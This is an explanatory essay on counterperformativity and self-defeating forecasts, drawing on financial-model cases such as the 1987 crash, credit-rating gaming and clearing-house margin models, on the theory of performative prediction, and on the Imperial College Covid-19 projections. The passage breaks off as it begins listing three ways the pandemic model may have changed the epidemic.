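# Counterperformativity and self-defeating forecasts of AI risk

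## What counterperformativity means and how it differs from a self-defeating prophecy

Counterperformativity occurs when using a model, theory or forecast makes the world less like the one it describes. The idea matters for forecasts of AI catastrophe because people who take such a forecast seriously may act to prevent the catastrophe. If the forecast fails for that reason, its failure is poor evidence that the danger was never real.

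The term "counterperformativity" comes from the sociology of finance. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), Donald MacKenzie studied how mathematical models of markets changed the markets in which traders used them. The title borrows from the economist Milton Friedman, who had called economic theory an "engine" for analysing the world rather than a photograph of it. MacKenzie used "engine" in a stronger sense, to mean that financial economics altered its surroundings.

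This claim draws on two earlier ideas. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the word "performative" for utterances that do something rather than describe something. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow", for example, has made a bet by saying so. The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the term to economics, which in his view "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". By economics he meant every activity that aims to understand, analyse or equip markets, which includes traders' formulas as well as journal articles.

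### Four kinds of performativity

MacKenzie distinguished four ways in which economics can enter an economy. The broadest is generic performativity, which requires only that traders, regulators, policy makers or others use some piece of economics, such as a theory, model, concept, procedure or data set, whether or not it affects the outcome. For example, the designers of the auctions in which the United States sold parts of the communications spectrum drew on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Critics have suggested that the outcome would have been essentially the same without it. If they are right, the auctions were performative only in the generic sense.

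In effective performativity, the use of economics gives an economic process features or outcomes that it would otherwise have lacked. A likely case is the "Chicago Boys", Chilean economists whom Friedman and his University of Chicago colleagues trained between 1955 and 1964. They set about rebuilding Chile's economy on free-market lines, especially under General Pinochet's government.

The other two kinds concern the direction of the effect. In Barnesian performativity, using a piece of economics in practice makes economic processes more like the way economics depicts them, while in counterperformativity it makes them less like that. Barnesian performativity is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who had stressed how much of social life confirms itself. For example, metal disks are money because people treat them as money, and Robin Hood is an outlaw if an absolute monarch designates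 him one.

MacKenzie's main candidate for Barnesian performativity is the Black–Scholes–Merton model, the standard mathematical model of option prices, which appeared in 1973. (An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price on or before a set date.) At first, market prices fitted the model only roughly. Traders in Chicago then began "spreading", which meant using the model to find options that were cheap or expensive relative to one another and trading on the differences. Their trading shrank those differences. The financial economist Mark Rubinstein examined the same differences in the most thorough early tests of the model, and by the standards of social science it fitted the prices of 1976 to 1978 well. MacKenzie thinks it plausible that the traders helped the model pass these tests, but he offers this as a conjecture because the prices might have converged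 for other reasons.

MacKenzie's main candidate for counterperformativity is the stock market crash of 1987, but market "anomalies" are a simpler example. These are price patterns, found by economists who test markets, that seem to offer investors unusual profits. MacKenzie reports that investors' trading on these patterns seems often to have reduced or eliminated them. The description of an anomaly can therefore become less accurate because people use it. The same trades bring the market closer to the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all available information. On MacKenzie's definitions, then, one set of trades can be counterperformative for the description of an anomaly and Barnesian for the theory that the anomaly contradicted. An event is therefore counterperformative only in relation to a particular description of the market.

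Every Barnesian or counterperformative case is also effective, and every effective case is also generic. If a model's effects don't change its accuracy, it is neither Barnesian nor counterperformative, however large those effects are.

### Merton's two prophecies

The sociologist Robert K. Merton (not the economist of the option model) had described a similar pair decades earlier. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank, the Last National, in 1932. The bank is sound, and a large part of its resources is liquid. Then a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors line up to withdraw their savings, the lines make other depositors anxious, and within two days the rumour is true. By Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins with "a false definition of the situation", which provokes behaviour that makes the false belief come true. He thought this pattern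 occurred only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

In a footnote, Merton described the converse, which he called the "suicidal prophecy". Such a prophecy so alters human behaviour, from the course it would have taken without the prophecy, "that it fails to be borne out". He called the type important but did not pursue it there, and referred readers to his 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. His example in that article was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and the masses would grow poorer. Socialist agitation helped workers to organise and bargain collectively, which slowed the trend Marx had predicted. Later writers mostly say "self-defeating" or "self-negating". Merton's definition compares what people did with what they would have done without the prophecy, so it excludes predictions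 that would have failed anyway.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the self-fulfilling kind into steps:

1. X believes that Y is p.
2. X therefore does b.
3. Because X does b, Y becomes p.

If X had believed something else, Y would have turned out differently. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the order of events and think their belief merely followed the facts. The depositors, for example, think the bank was insolvent all along. A suicidal prophecy also starts with a belief and an action, but the action keeps Y from becoming p. Biggs leaves this kind out for lack of space and notes that it has attracted little attention.

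### Why a new word

Biggs lists Barnesian performativity among the later names for the self-fulfilling prophecy. By the same logic, counterperformativity would be a new name for the self-defeating prophecy. MacKenzie anticipated this objection and gave three reasons, some stronger than others, for using his own terms.

One reason is that his terms present the strong effects as special cases of something more general, the building of economics into the infrastructure of markets. The spectrum auctions show why this is useful. Merton's two terms don't cover a theory that people use without any result, or one that changes a great deal without becoming more or less accurate. An investigator who has only those terms may jump from "they used it" to "it came true because they used it". But this advantage is one of method, and a careful investigator could get it with Merton's terms too.

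The most substantial reason for the distinction is that a prophecy works through what people believe, whereas a model can also work through algorithms, procedures, routines and devices. A model can therefore have effects even if its users doubt it, do not know its details or have never heard of it. Index funds are an example. They automatically track a market index by buying the shares in it, an idea that grew out of financial economics. One theory in that field, the Capital Asset Pricing Model, implied that all investors hold the same portfolio of risky assets. This was plainly false, which troubled William Sharpe, who developed the model. MacKenzie notes that the implication became less untrue as index funds became popular.

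A saver who buys an index fund because the fees are low contributes to that change without holding any view of the model. Biggs's first step is missing, since nobody has to believe that Y is p. At the Last National Bank, by contrast, depositors would have left their money where it was if none of them had believed the rumour. Belief still matters in the index-fund case, because somebody had to trust the underlying research enough to launch the first funds, but the people whose actions produce the effect need not hold that belief themselves.

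The remaining reason is that "prophecy" suggests a false or arbitrary belief that comes true merely because it spreads. MacKenzie did not want to imply that any option formula would have made itself true if people with enough authority had proposed it. He imagines that Black and Scholes had made a mistake in their algebra and published a formula that gave half or double the proper price. If traders had adopted it, either the buyers or the sellers of options would have lost money systematically, and other traders could have made low-risk profits from the mispricing, so the formula would not have lasted.

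That example works well against the idea of an arbitrary belief that fulfils itself. It does much less to distinguish counterperformativity from the suicidal prophecy, because Merton's footnote doesn't require a suicidal prophecy to start out false. The footnote compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so a suicidal prophecy can be a prediction that would have been right if nobody had heard it.

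The main difference is that a self-defeating prophecy requires people to believe it and act on that belief, whereas counterperformativity only requires people to use the model. The two ideas are almost the same when a prediction works by persuading its audience, as a published forecast of AI catastrophe usually does. They differ when an organisation writes a model into a rule, because its staff can follow the rule without believing the model.

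### Causing and constituting

Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects to how the term has been borrowed from Austin. Saying "I promise to deliver the paper by the deadline" constitutes the promise, in Mäki's term, rather than causing it. A financial model can change a market only through a long causal chain, in which people learn it, apply it, calculate with it, persuade others and invest. Similarly, engineers use physics to build bridges, and the use makes a difference, but it would make little sense to say that physics performs bridges. He thinks the loose usage does harm because the causal chain does include real performatives, such as contracts and agreements, and using one word for everything hides them.

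MacKenzie's illustrations invite this complaint. A king's word immediately makes Robin Hood an outlaw, and no theory of option prices works like that. But MacKenzie's argument does not depend on the comparison. In the same book, he treats a model's effect on a market as a question of historical or social-scientific causation, which evidence can inform without settling. He had also dropped an earlier label, "Austinian", because readers took it to invoke the philosophy of language. One can fully accept Mäki's distinction and still hold that using a model sometimes makes it less accurate.

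Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* (2026), also disputes Mäki's reading of Austin. Austin first drew a sharp contrast between utterances that state facts and utterances that perform actions, but abandoned it because he concluded that stating a fact is also an action. He then distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, such as making a bet, from what a speaker brings about by saying it, such as offending the listener. Mäki reserves "performative" for acts like the bet. Ortmann replies that Callon and MacKenzie were mostly interested in the effects economists bring about by what they assert, and that nothing in Austin forbids calling those effects performative.

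Ortmann is not content with MacKenzie's categories either. If the participants in a market switch to a new model, they have already changed the process in which they participate, so the line between generic and effective performativity is hard to draw. Nor do the definitions carry over to other sciences, since remote astronomical processes have no participants. Ortmann's own classification asks how far the spreading of a claim affects the thing that the claim refers to:

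- Generic performativity covers any effect on the world at all. "Pluto is not a planet" may change what people do, but it leaves Pluto alone.
- Reflexive performativity requires that the effects reach the claim's own subject and bear on whether the claim is true or the model accurate. "The bank is unstable" can do this.
- Constitutive performativity is the limiting case, in which the utterance makes its own subject, as "I resign" does.

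Ortmann's scheme also covers the bridge example. Engineers who use physics to build bridges change the landscape but leave the physics exactly as accurate as before, so the case is only generic performativity. Reflexive performativity includes Barnesian performativity, counterperformativity and both of Merton's prophecies. The drawback is that the term doesn't distinguish between gains and losses in accuracy. That distinction is what matters for forecasts that may defeat themselves, which is a good reason to keep MacKenzie's two terms.

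### The charge of labelling after the fact

The organisation theorist Teppo Felin made a blunter criticism in a blog post. Foss (2006), in *Pomo Periscope VI*, quoted the post with approval, though Foss admitted to not having read MacKenzie's book. Felin understood the performativity thesis as the claim that theories create reality whether they are true or false. When a theory's predictions fail, its defenders call the failure counterperformativity, which Felin found "suspiciously convenient for retrospective story-telling". If success and failure both support the thesis, it is hard to see what evidence could count against it.

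The wider point about truth reappeared in *Performativity of Theory, Arbitrary Conventions, and Possible Worlds* (2009), where Felin and Foss argued that writers on performativity neglect human nature and the limits of what is possible. MacKenzie already grants much of this in his example of the botched formula, since a formula that steadily loses its users money cannot make itself true.

The definition addresses the charge of convenient labelling because it excludes ordinary misfires and requires that the use of the model itself produce the contrary result. The Capital Asset Pricing Model's false implication that all investors hold the same portfolio is therefore not counterperformative, since practical use of the theory moved investors towards that prediction. MacKenzie was also cautious about the case that would have suited him best. After the 1987 crash, option prices stopped fitting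 the Black–Scholes–Merton model, and a trading method derived from option theory may have made the crash worse, but he concluded that it seems impossible to determine how large a part the method played.

Felin's complaint still has some merit. MacKenzie's classification gives no rule for predicting whether using a particular model will make it more or less accurate, and when there is little evidence about causes, a writer can choose the label that suits the story. The best protection is to require separate evidence for each part of the definition.

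### A three-part test

A case counts as counterperformative only if it meets three conditions:

1. People used the model or forecast.
2. The use had an effect.
3. The effect moved the world away from what the model or forecast described.

Whether people use a model is the easiest thing to establish. Even so, MacKenzie advises looking beyond what they say and write to the procedures and devices they work with, which may contain a model that nobody mentions.

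To show that using a model had an effect, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Situations that differ in their use of a model usually differ in other ways too, so some conjecture is unavoidable.

The last condition is harder to assess than it looks, because both the description and the state of the world can be difficult to establish. The Black–Scholes–Merton model gives an option price only after someone supplies an estimate of the share's volatility, which nobody can observe directly. Market prices can also be unclear. MacKenzie cites a case from Rubinstein's records in which identical options on Polaroid shares traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price apparently stayed at $37.50.

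The kind of statement also matters. Ortmann gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient what would happen if the patient exercised more. The patient's response may change how long the patient lives, but it does not change the link between exercise and health, so the doctor's statement remains as true as it was. By contrast, an unconditional prediction that the patient will die by a certain year meets all three conditions if the patient hears it, takes up exercise and outlives the date as a result.

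## Three ways in which financial models have undermined themselves

In *New Left Review* (2018), MacKenzie and the literary theorist Alice Bamford describe three ways in which using a financial model can make it less accurate. Traders who hedge with the model may move the prices it describes. Sellers may game a model that regulators or rating agencies rely on. And an institution may adopt a model hoping that using it will keep the world it describes from becoming real, which MacKenzie and Bamford call deliberate counterperformativity. Their example of hedging, the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, is the most dramatic of their cases and the one in which cause and effect are hardest to establish.

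### How to copy an option

A put option gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a set price, called the strike price. An investor whose shares trade at $35 might buy a put with a strike price of $30. However far the shares fall, she can still sell them for $30, so the put works as insurance.

The Black–Scholes–Merton model prices an option by working out what it would cost to copy it. Under the model's assumptions, a trader can hold a continuously adjusted mix of shares and cash, called the replicating portfolio, that always pays what the option pays. If the option cost more than its copy, traders could sell the option, buy the copy and keep the difference without risk. As MacKenzie explained in *Fear in the Markets* (2000), such trades push the two prices together.

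A made-up example with a single price change shows how the copying works. Suppose a share costs $100 and will end at either $110 or $90, and interest rates are zero. A put with a strike price of $100 will pay nothing if the share rises and $10 if it falls. To copy the put, a trader borrows half a share, sells it for $50, adds $5 and keeps the $55 in cash. If the share ends at $110, buying back the half share costs $55 and leaves nothing. If it ends at $90, buying it back costs $45 and leaves $10. The copy cost $5, so the put is worth $5, however likely the share is to rise.

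The full model replaces the two outcomes with a random walk in continuous time, in which successive price changes are independent and very large ones are extremely rare. The trader must then keep changing the number of shares as the price moves.

The only model input that is hard to measure is the share's volatility, or how much its price will fluctuate before the option expires. Traders learned to run the model backwards, starting from an option's market price and solving for the volatility that would produce it, called the option's implied volatility. Since volatility is a property of the share, under the model all options on one share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, and a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line.

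### How traders may have flattened the line

When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, the trader Mathew Gladstein found that options to buy shares were selling for 30–40% more than the prices Scholes and Merton had calculated for him. He phoned Scholes in a panic to say the model was "a joke". Scholes consulted Merton and insisted that the model was right, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to trade with.

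MacKenzie's *Is Economics Performative?* (2007) describes how the Black-Scholes model reached the trading floor. Calculators were too slow for most traders, so Fischer Black sold them printed sheets of theoretical prices. In 1975, he charged $300 a month for sheets covering 100 stocks. His instructions to subscribers explained spreading, which meant buying options with relatively low implied volatility and selling options with relatively high implied volatility. These trades would tend to flatten the graph of implied volatility.

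In Rubinstein's tests, the prices of options that differed only in strike price typically deviated from the model by around 2%. For options on stock indices, which arrived in the 1980s, the deviation was around 1%. Traders who doubted the model also helped bring market prices close to it. Some sellers thought the model's prices were too low, but they had to lower their own towards them or lose business to competitors who trusted the model.

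The model's influence on prices is hard to prove because the new exchange opened just as the model appeared. The exchange replaced private deals through brokers with standardised contracts and open competition, which alone could have lowered prices. The flat line is better evidence of the model's influence than the general fall in prices, because spreading acted directly on differences in implied volatility.

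### Why portfolio insurance sells into a fall

In 1976 the financial economist Hayne Leland realised that investors who wanted the protection of a put could copy one instead of buying it. Someone who already owns shares does this by holding fewer shares and more cash. In the example above, an investor with one share who adds the copied put ends up with half a share and $55. The further the price falls below the strike price, the more certain the put is to pay, and the fewer shares the insured investor should hold. Investors using this method therefore sell as prices fall and buy as they rise.

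Take an invented fund worth $100 million. The percentages are illustrative, and no actual insurer's rule lies behind them.

1. The fund starts with 70% of its money in shares, so it has $70 million in shares and $30 million in cash.
2. The share index falls 5%. The shares are now worth $66.5 million and the whole fund $96.5 million.
3. At this lower level, the rule calls for only 50% in shares, which is $48.25 million.
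4. The fund sells the difference, about $18 million of shares.

A single fund of this size would hardly affect the market, but many funds were following similar rules by 1987. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former member of the official task force on the crash recalls that investors were hedging $60–90 billion of shares in this way. If funds worth that much had all followed the invented rule, a 5% fall would have required them to sell about $11–16 billion of shares. Sales on that scale could push the index down again, and the rule would then require more sales.

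The model excludes this second round of selling because its share price follows a random walk however much the hedgers sell. That is a reasonable approximation for one small trader, but a poor one for a strategy that many large funds share. Traders call the danger a "gamma trap", after the Greek letter for the rate at which the required hedge changes as the price moves.

Most insurers sold futures on the S&P 500 index instead of shares, because futures were cheaper to trade. Their selling could still affect the stock market through index arbitrage. If futures became cheap relative to the shares in the index, arbitrageurs would buy the futures and sell the shares. Share prices would fall, and the insurers would have to sell more futures. The final report of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), the US futures regulator, calls this account the "cascade theory".

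### The crash of 19 October 1987

The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% that day, its worst one-day fall ever. The broader S&P 500 index fell about 20%. Futures on the index should have moved with it, but they fell 29%. Rubinstein and another financial economist, Jens Jackwerth, later calculated that if prices had followed the model's random walk, the probability of such a fall in the futures would have been 10 to the power of −160, which is a decimal point followed by 159 zeros and a 1.

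The futures trader at Leland's own firm told his bosses that prices would "go to zero" if he tried to make all the sales that copying a put required. The insurer Wells Fargo sold almost $1.1 billion of shares from General Motors' portfolio on the New York Stock Exchange, in 13 blocks of 2 million shares each, then stopped at about 2 pm, according to Financial History (2018). More hedging sales were probably still due.

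The night was almost as dangerous as the day. After a normal day's trading at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, losers paid winners about $120 million. MacKenzie reports that buyers of S&P futures now owed sellers 20 times that amount. The exchange secured the last of the money three minutes before its first markets were due to open.

Option prices have not returned to the old pattern. When Rubinstein repeated his test on prices from after the crash, a slope or curve known as the volatility skew had replaced the flat line. In this pattern, options that protect against a large fall are relatively expensive. The skew is too large to be explained entirely by traders having learned that extreme falls happen, and MacKenzie suggests that it is partly the options market's collective defence against another crisis.

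### Whether the insurers caused it

The main official inquiry, by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, cited portfolio insurers' sales as a major part of the crash. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* drew on the CFTC's data on large traders, which identified four portfolio insurers among the main participants in the futures market. Portfolio insurance accounted for 12–24% of the selling in S&P 500 futures around the crash. That is a large share for one strategy, but other sellers still accounted for at least three-quarters of the total.

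The possible influence of portfolio insurers on the crash depended on how much they sold compared with how much others were willing to buy at the time. The General Motors blocks alone came to roughly 4% of the New York exchange's volume that day, going by the CFTC's figures for total trading. Defenders of portfolio insurance could point to its small share of the whole market, since Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987) put the insured assets at perhaps $60 billion, only 2% of the value of all shares before the crash. But this comparison understates the insurers' possible influence, because most shareholders do not trade on a given day.

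Evidence about timing counts more strongly against the cascade theory. An earlier CFTC report (1988) examined trading within the day and cast "substantial doubt" on the theory as an explanation for the morning of 19 October. It also questioned whether futures prices had been leading the stock market down. The theory needs index arbitrage to link futures to shares, but index arbitrage made up only about 9% of New York volume that day. These findings weaken one version of the case against the insurers, but they do not rule out that the insurers contributed later in the day, or by selling shares directly, as they did on behalf of General Motors.

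Stock markets in many other countries also fell steeply that October, including some where portfolio insurance was rare, so a market could evidently crash without it. But the American fall might have been smaller without portfolio insurers, and bad news from New York could have spread to markets that had no such insurers.

It is hardest to know what the insured funds would have done without portfolio insurance, and trading records don't show this. Some might have panicked and sold anyway. Others might have held fewer shares to begin with, because insurance had made a large holding seem safe. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, treated portfolio insurance as one of several investor fashions that played a part in the crash, which seems sensible.

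MacKenzie leaves open what part the insurers played in the crash, so he calls it counterperformative only if they made it worse. The evidence supports only this conditional claim. In 2007 he put a question mark after "Counterperformativity" in a section heading. The 2018 article keeps the condition for most of its discussion but then states without it that using the model undermined the model's central postulates.

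The lasting skew is an example of a model undermining itself only if portfolio insurance made the crash worse. Otherwise, the skew was a response to a crash that the model had not helped to cause.

### Brisset's objection

MacKenzie and the sociologist Yuval Millo argued in 2003 that traders' use of the model helped option prices to match it between 1973 and 1987. Nicolas Brisset replies in *On Performativity* (2017) that the model never became self-fulfilling. He considers the crash empirical proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the model.

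Part of this is well supported. Research in the 1960s had already shown that extreme movements in share prices were far more frequent than the model's random walk implies. Option prices could therefore match the formula while share prices continued to violate its main assumption. The crash would then have exposed a mismatch that already existed.

But MacKenzie's claim about the years before 1987 requires only that using the model brought markets closer to it, not that they came to match it completely. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) gives an example, unrelated to the size of price movements, in which using the model helped make one of its assumptions true. The model assumes that traders can buy shares entirely with borrowed money, which US rules normally prevented. Professional options traders won an exemption for shares they held as a hedge, provided that the amount stayed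 close to what the model prescribed.

Brisset's objection is a stronger one against the claim of counterperformativity. If the model had always been wrong about extreme falls, an extreme fall does not by itself show that using the model made it less accurate. One would have to show that portfolio insurance made such falls more likely or more severe. The probability of 10 to the power of −160 does not show this, because it measures only the size of the model's error.

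### Gaming the credit-rating models

Before the banking crisis of 2007–08, rating agencies used mathematical models to grade securities built from pools of mortgages and other debts. Many large investors could buy only, or mainly, securities with good ratings, and bank regulators used the ratings to help decide how much capital a bank needed to absorb losses.

The rating agencies published the details of their models and let the firms that built the securities download the models as software. A firm could try a pool of loans, run the software, swap some loans and run it again until it had the most profitable pool that would still get the rating it wanted. Two of MacKenzie's interviewees had helped build systems that automated this search.

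Suppose two pools would both earn the top rating, but the loans in one pay 6% interest and those in the other pay 7%. The firm prefers the 7% pool. Lenders usually charge more because they see more risk, so that pool is probably riskier in a way the model doesn't capture. As firms across the market made such choices, the securities filled with worse and worse loans while the ratings stayed much the same. Demand for high-yielding loans then encouraged more reckless lending.

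MacKenzie and Bamford report that securities backed by subprime mortgages defaulted at around a hundred times the rates that the agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in a 2006 model. They consider the assumptions perfectly defensible on the evidence of earlier years, but argue that firms used them to build securities unlike the ones the evidence came from.

The hundredfold gap does not measure the effect of gaming, because house prices also collapsed and many loans would have gone bad even if nobody had optimised against the models. The evidence for gaming comes from how the securities were built, and it is more direct than any evidence available for 1987. Gaming also did not require firms to believe the models, since a firm that knew where a model understated risk was best placed to profit from the error.

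### Deliberate counterperformativity

The Options Clearing Corporation stands between the two sides of every trade on a US options exchange. If a trader cannot pay, the trader's clearing firm takes the loss, and if that firm fails too, the corporation has to meet the obligation. To protect itself, it requires clearing firms to deposit money, called margin, and uses a risk model to set the amount. It had good reason to worry about crashes, because in 1987 the Federal Reserve had to step in to keep the corporation's leading member firm from going bankrupt.

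The corporation came to see that a risk model could make a crash worse if it used the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve on which extreme events are very rare. A large fall sharply raises such a model's estimate of volatility. Suppose a share index moves by about 1% on each of 99 days and then falls 20% on the next. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, rises from about 1% to about 2.2%. If margin rises in proportion, firms must find more than twice as much money in the middle of a crash. They may have to sell assets to raise it, which pushes prices down further. A former member of the corporation's staff described this to MacKenzie as "a secondary feedback effect that adds to the volatility".

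The corporation therefore switched to a Lévy distribution, from a family that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had championed in the 1960s. These distributions have a parameter called alpha, which is above 0 and at most 2. An alpha of 2 gives the normal distribution, and lower values make extreme events more likely, giving the distribution "fatter tails". Below 2 the standard deviation is infinite, so the usual statistical methods don't work, which is a large part of why financial economists had abandoned these distributions. After painstaking work, the corporation settled on an alpha of around 1.65.

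Under such a distribution, a crash is not very surprising, so a single extreme day barely changes the estimates and the margin requirement does not jump sharply. In exchange, firms probably have to deposit more in calm times. The corporation hoped that assuming catastrophes were fairly likely would make them less likely. Its alpha of 1.65 was its best estimate from the data, and that estimate would become less accurate if the approach succeeded. MacKenzie and Bamford document this aim but give no evidence on whether it made later crashes milder.

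The corporation also did not need to alarm anyone, because it wrote its assumption about extreme events into the margin formula. Clearing firms had to deposit what the formula required, whether or not they expected a crash or had heard of Lévy.

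## Whether a forecast that changes its own outcome can be accurate

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible. In van Basshuysen's account of the argument in *Performative Power in Science*, firms adjust their production when an authoritative forecast of the business cycle becomes public, which changes the cycle and makes the forecast false. A second forecast that allows for this adjustment doesn't help, because firms respond to that one too, potentially leading to an endless series of false forecasts.

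*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two replies from 1954, both arguing that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, in which a published prediction can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

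Suppose that publishing a probability p of a disaster makes the true probability 0.5 − 0.4p. This invented formula represents people doing more to prevent a disaster when the published risk is higher.

If announcing a risk of p makes the true risk 0.5 − 0.4p, a forecaster who announces 50% brings the true risk down to 30%. If she corrects the forecast to 30%, people relax a little and the risk rises to 38%. Announcing 38% brings it to about 35%. The corrections get smaller, and the forecast approaches about 36%. If she announces that figure, people do just enough to make the true risk match it, so the forecast is self-consistent.

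Repeated corrections do not always converge like this. If announcing a probability p made the true probability 1 − p, a forecast of 30% would produce 70%, correcting it to 70% would produce 30%, and so on forever. This is Morgenstern's endless series, yet a forecast of 50% would be self-consistent. His argument therefore shows that correcting a forecast step by step can fail, but not that every possible forecast is false.

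If people's response to a forecast is continuous, so that a tiny change in the published probability never makes the true probability jump, at least one self-consistent forecast must exist. This can be shown on a graph with the published probability along the bottom and the true probability up the side. A forecast is self-consistent wherever the response curve meets the diagonal on which the two probabilities are equal. Because the true probability cannot be below 0% or above 100%, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. An unbroken curve between those points must meet the diagonal somewhere.

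This argument proves that an accurate number exists but doesn't show how to find it. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react, which depends partly on who publishes the forecast. Van Basshuysen argues that a forecast's influence depends on how many people it reaches, whether they believe it and whether it matters to them. In the first example, if nobody read the forecast, the accurate number would be 50% instead of 36%.

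The self-consistent forecast also does not prevent the most harm. Announcing 36% leaves the risk at 36%, while announcing 50% lowers it to 30% and announcing 100% lowers it to 10%. A forecaster who wants to prevent the disaster therefore has a reason to exaggerate.

### When no single number is right

In another invented example, people act only if the published risk exceeds 50%, and the risk is 60% if they do nothing and 10% if they act. The true risk is therefore 60% after any forecast of 50% or less, and 10% after any higher forecast. No published number matches the risk that follows it, because the true risk drops from above the forecast to below it at the 50% threshold without ever equalling it.

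Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can get around such jumps by randomising. The forecaster publishes predictions over many rounds and records the outcomes. A learning algorithm can then use this record to build a randomised forecasting rule whose errors very probably average out to almost zero. The errors also nearly cancel on each of a set of checks chosen in advance, which might be limited to older patients or to high forecasts. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Reactions to the forecast can be arbitrarily abrupt, but they must follow the same pattern in every round, and the forecast can change only the outcome, not the background facts used to make it.

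In the threshold example, the risk would be 60% whenever the forecaster announced 50%, and 10% whenever she announced 50.1%. If she announced 50% four times out of five and 50.1% the rest of the time, her average forecast would be about 50%, and the disaster would also happen about 50% of the time (four-fifths of 60% plus one-fifth of 10%). Checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike would miss that both forecasts are wrong.

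Perdomo gives an example of how little such accuracy can be worth. In it, the true probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it passes the checks but explains none of the variation in outcomes. If she had always announced 0%, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and her forecasts would have been almost perfect. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to consider how a forecast influences events as well as whether it matches them.

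The result is useful for a school or hospital that makes thousands of similar predictions, but it is little help in forecasting a disaster that can happen only once, because the forecaster has no earlier rounds to learn from and no later ones in which the errors can cancel out.

### Adding a condition

The forecaster in the threshold example can avoid the problem by publishing two numbers, a 60% risk if people do nothing and a 10% risk if they act. People read this and act, and both numbers remain correct because the forecast changed whether people acted but not the risk in either case.

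Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, examine when a forecast can be made correct by conditioning it on the action taken in response. In their main example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast for an epidemic is bad enough, which prevents the predicted cases. Forecasting the cases separately for each policy gives correct forecasts even though no unconditional forecast is correct. They prove that if we know only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast is connected to the outcome solely through the action it is conditioned on.

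This condition can fail in two ways. First, the forecast may affect the outcome other than through the named action. Suppose the named action is closing schools, and the published risk without closures is 60%. If the forecast frightens people into staying at home while schools are open, the risk without closures might fall to 45%. Publishing the conditional forecast would then have made it inaccurate. The forecaster could add more conditions, such as how much people stay at home, provided she can identify them all.

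A hidden factor may also influence both the action and the outcome. For example, a cautious public may press its government to act and take its own precautions. If the government does nothing despite an alarming forecast, the public is probably less cautious than usual. So when the government does nothing, the risk is higher after an alarming forecast than after a mild one.

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the usual ways of rewarding accuracy may not encourage forecasters to report it. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. It rewards honesty when the forecast cannot affect the event, but Boeken and colleagues show that such scores generally fail to do so when it can.

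Suppose a disaster is 99% likely without action and 30% likely with it. If an honest forecaster persuades people to act, the outcome remains uncertain and her average penalty is 0.21. If she falsely says that acting would make things worse, people do nothing, the disaster almost certainly happens and her average penalty is about 0.01. The lie goes undiscovered because nobody tries the action. One remedy Boeken and colleagues propose is to tie part of the forecaster's reward to how well the decision-maker fares.

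### What a disaster that didn't happen can show

A conditional warning such as "the risk is 60% if nobody acts" is not refuted when people act and the harm does not occur, because its condition was not met. An unconditional forecast of 60% is supposed to account for people's reactions. In the threshold example it would have been wrong, because publishing it lowered the risk to 10%. The absence of a disaster would not prove it wrong, however, since an event with a probability of 60% fails to happen four times in ten.

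Acting on a warning removes most of the evidence that could have shown whether it was right, so if no disaster follows, the warning is neither refuted nor confirmed. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the two-number forecast is right and that there was never any danger. If people act and no disaster follows, her confidence in the forecast should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because even a correct forecast implied a 90% chance of safety after action. If people had done nothing and no disaster had followed, it should have fallen to about 29%.

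If forecasts can change their own outcomes, poor forecasters have an excuse. *Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) notes that defenders of any bad model could dismiss later evidence against it by saying the model would have been right if people hadn't reacted.

### The Imperial College report on Covid-19

The difficulty became a public controversy after 16 March 2020, when Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London published projections for the Covid-19 epidemic in *Report 9*. They simulated people infecting one another at home, at school, at work and in the wider community, and estimated that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average. They projected that, with no control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour, 81% of people would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

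They called that condition "unlikely" in the same passage and also gave projections for other policies. The best policy for slowing the epidemic combined isolating cases, quarantining their households and protecting people over 70. It was still projected to leave about 250,000 people dead in Great Britain, with peak demand for critical care at least eight times what hospitals could provide. Under stricter policies, meant to make the epidemic shrink, projected deaths over two years ranged from 8,700 to 98,000, depending on the measures and how early they began. The team recommended the stricter policies.

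Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, identify three routes by which the model may have changed the epidemic:

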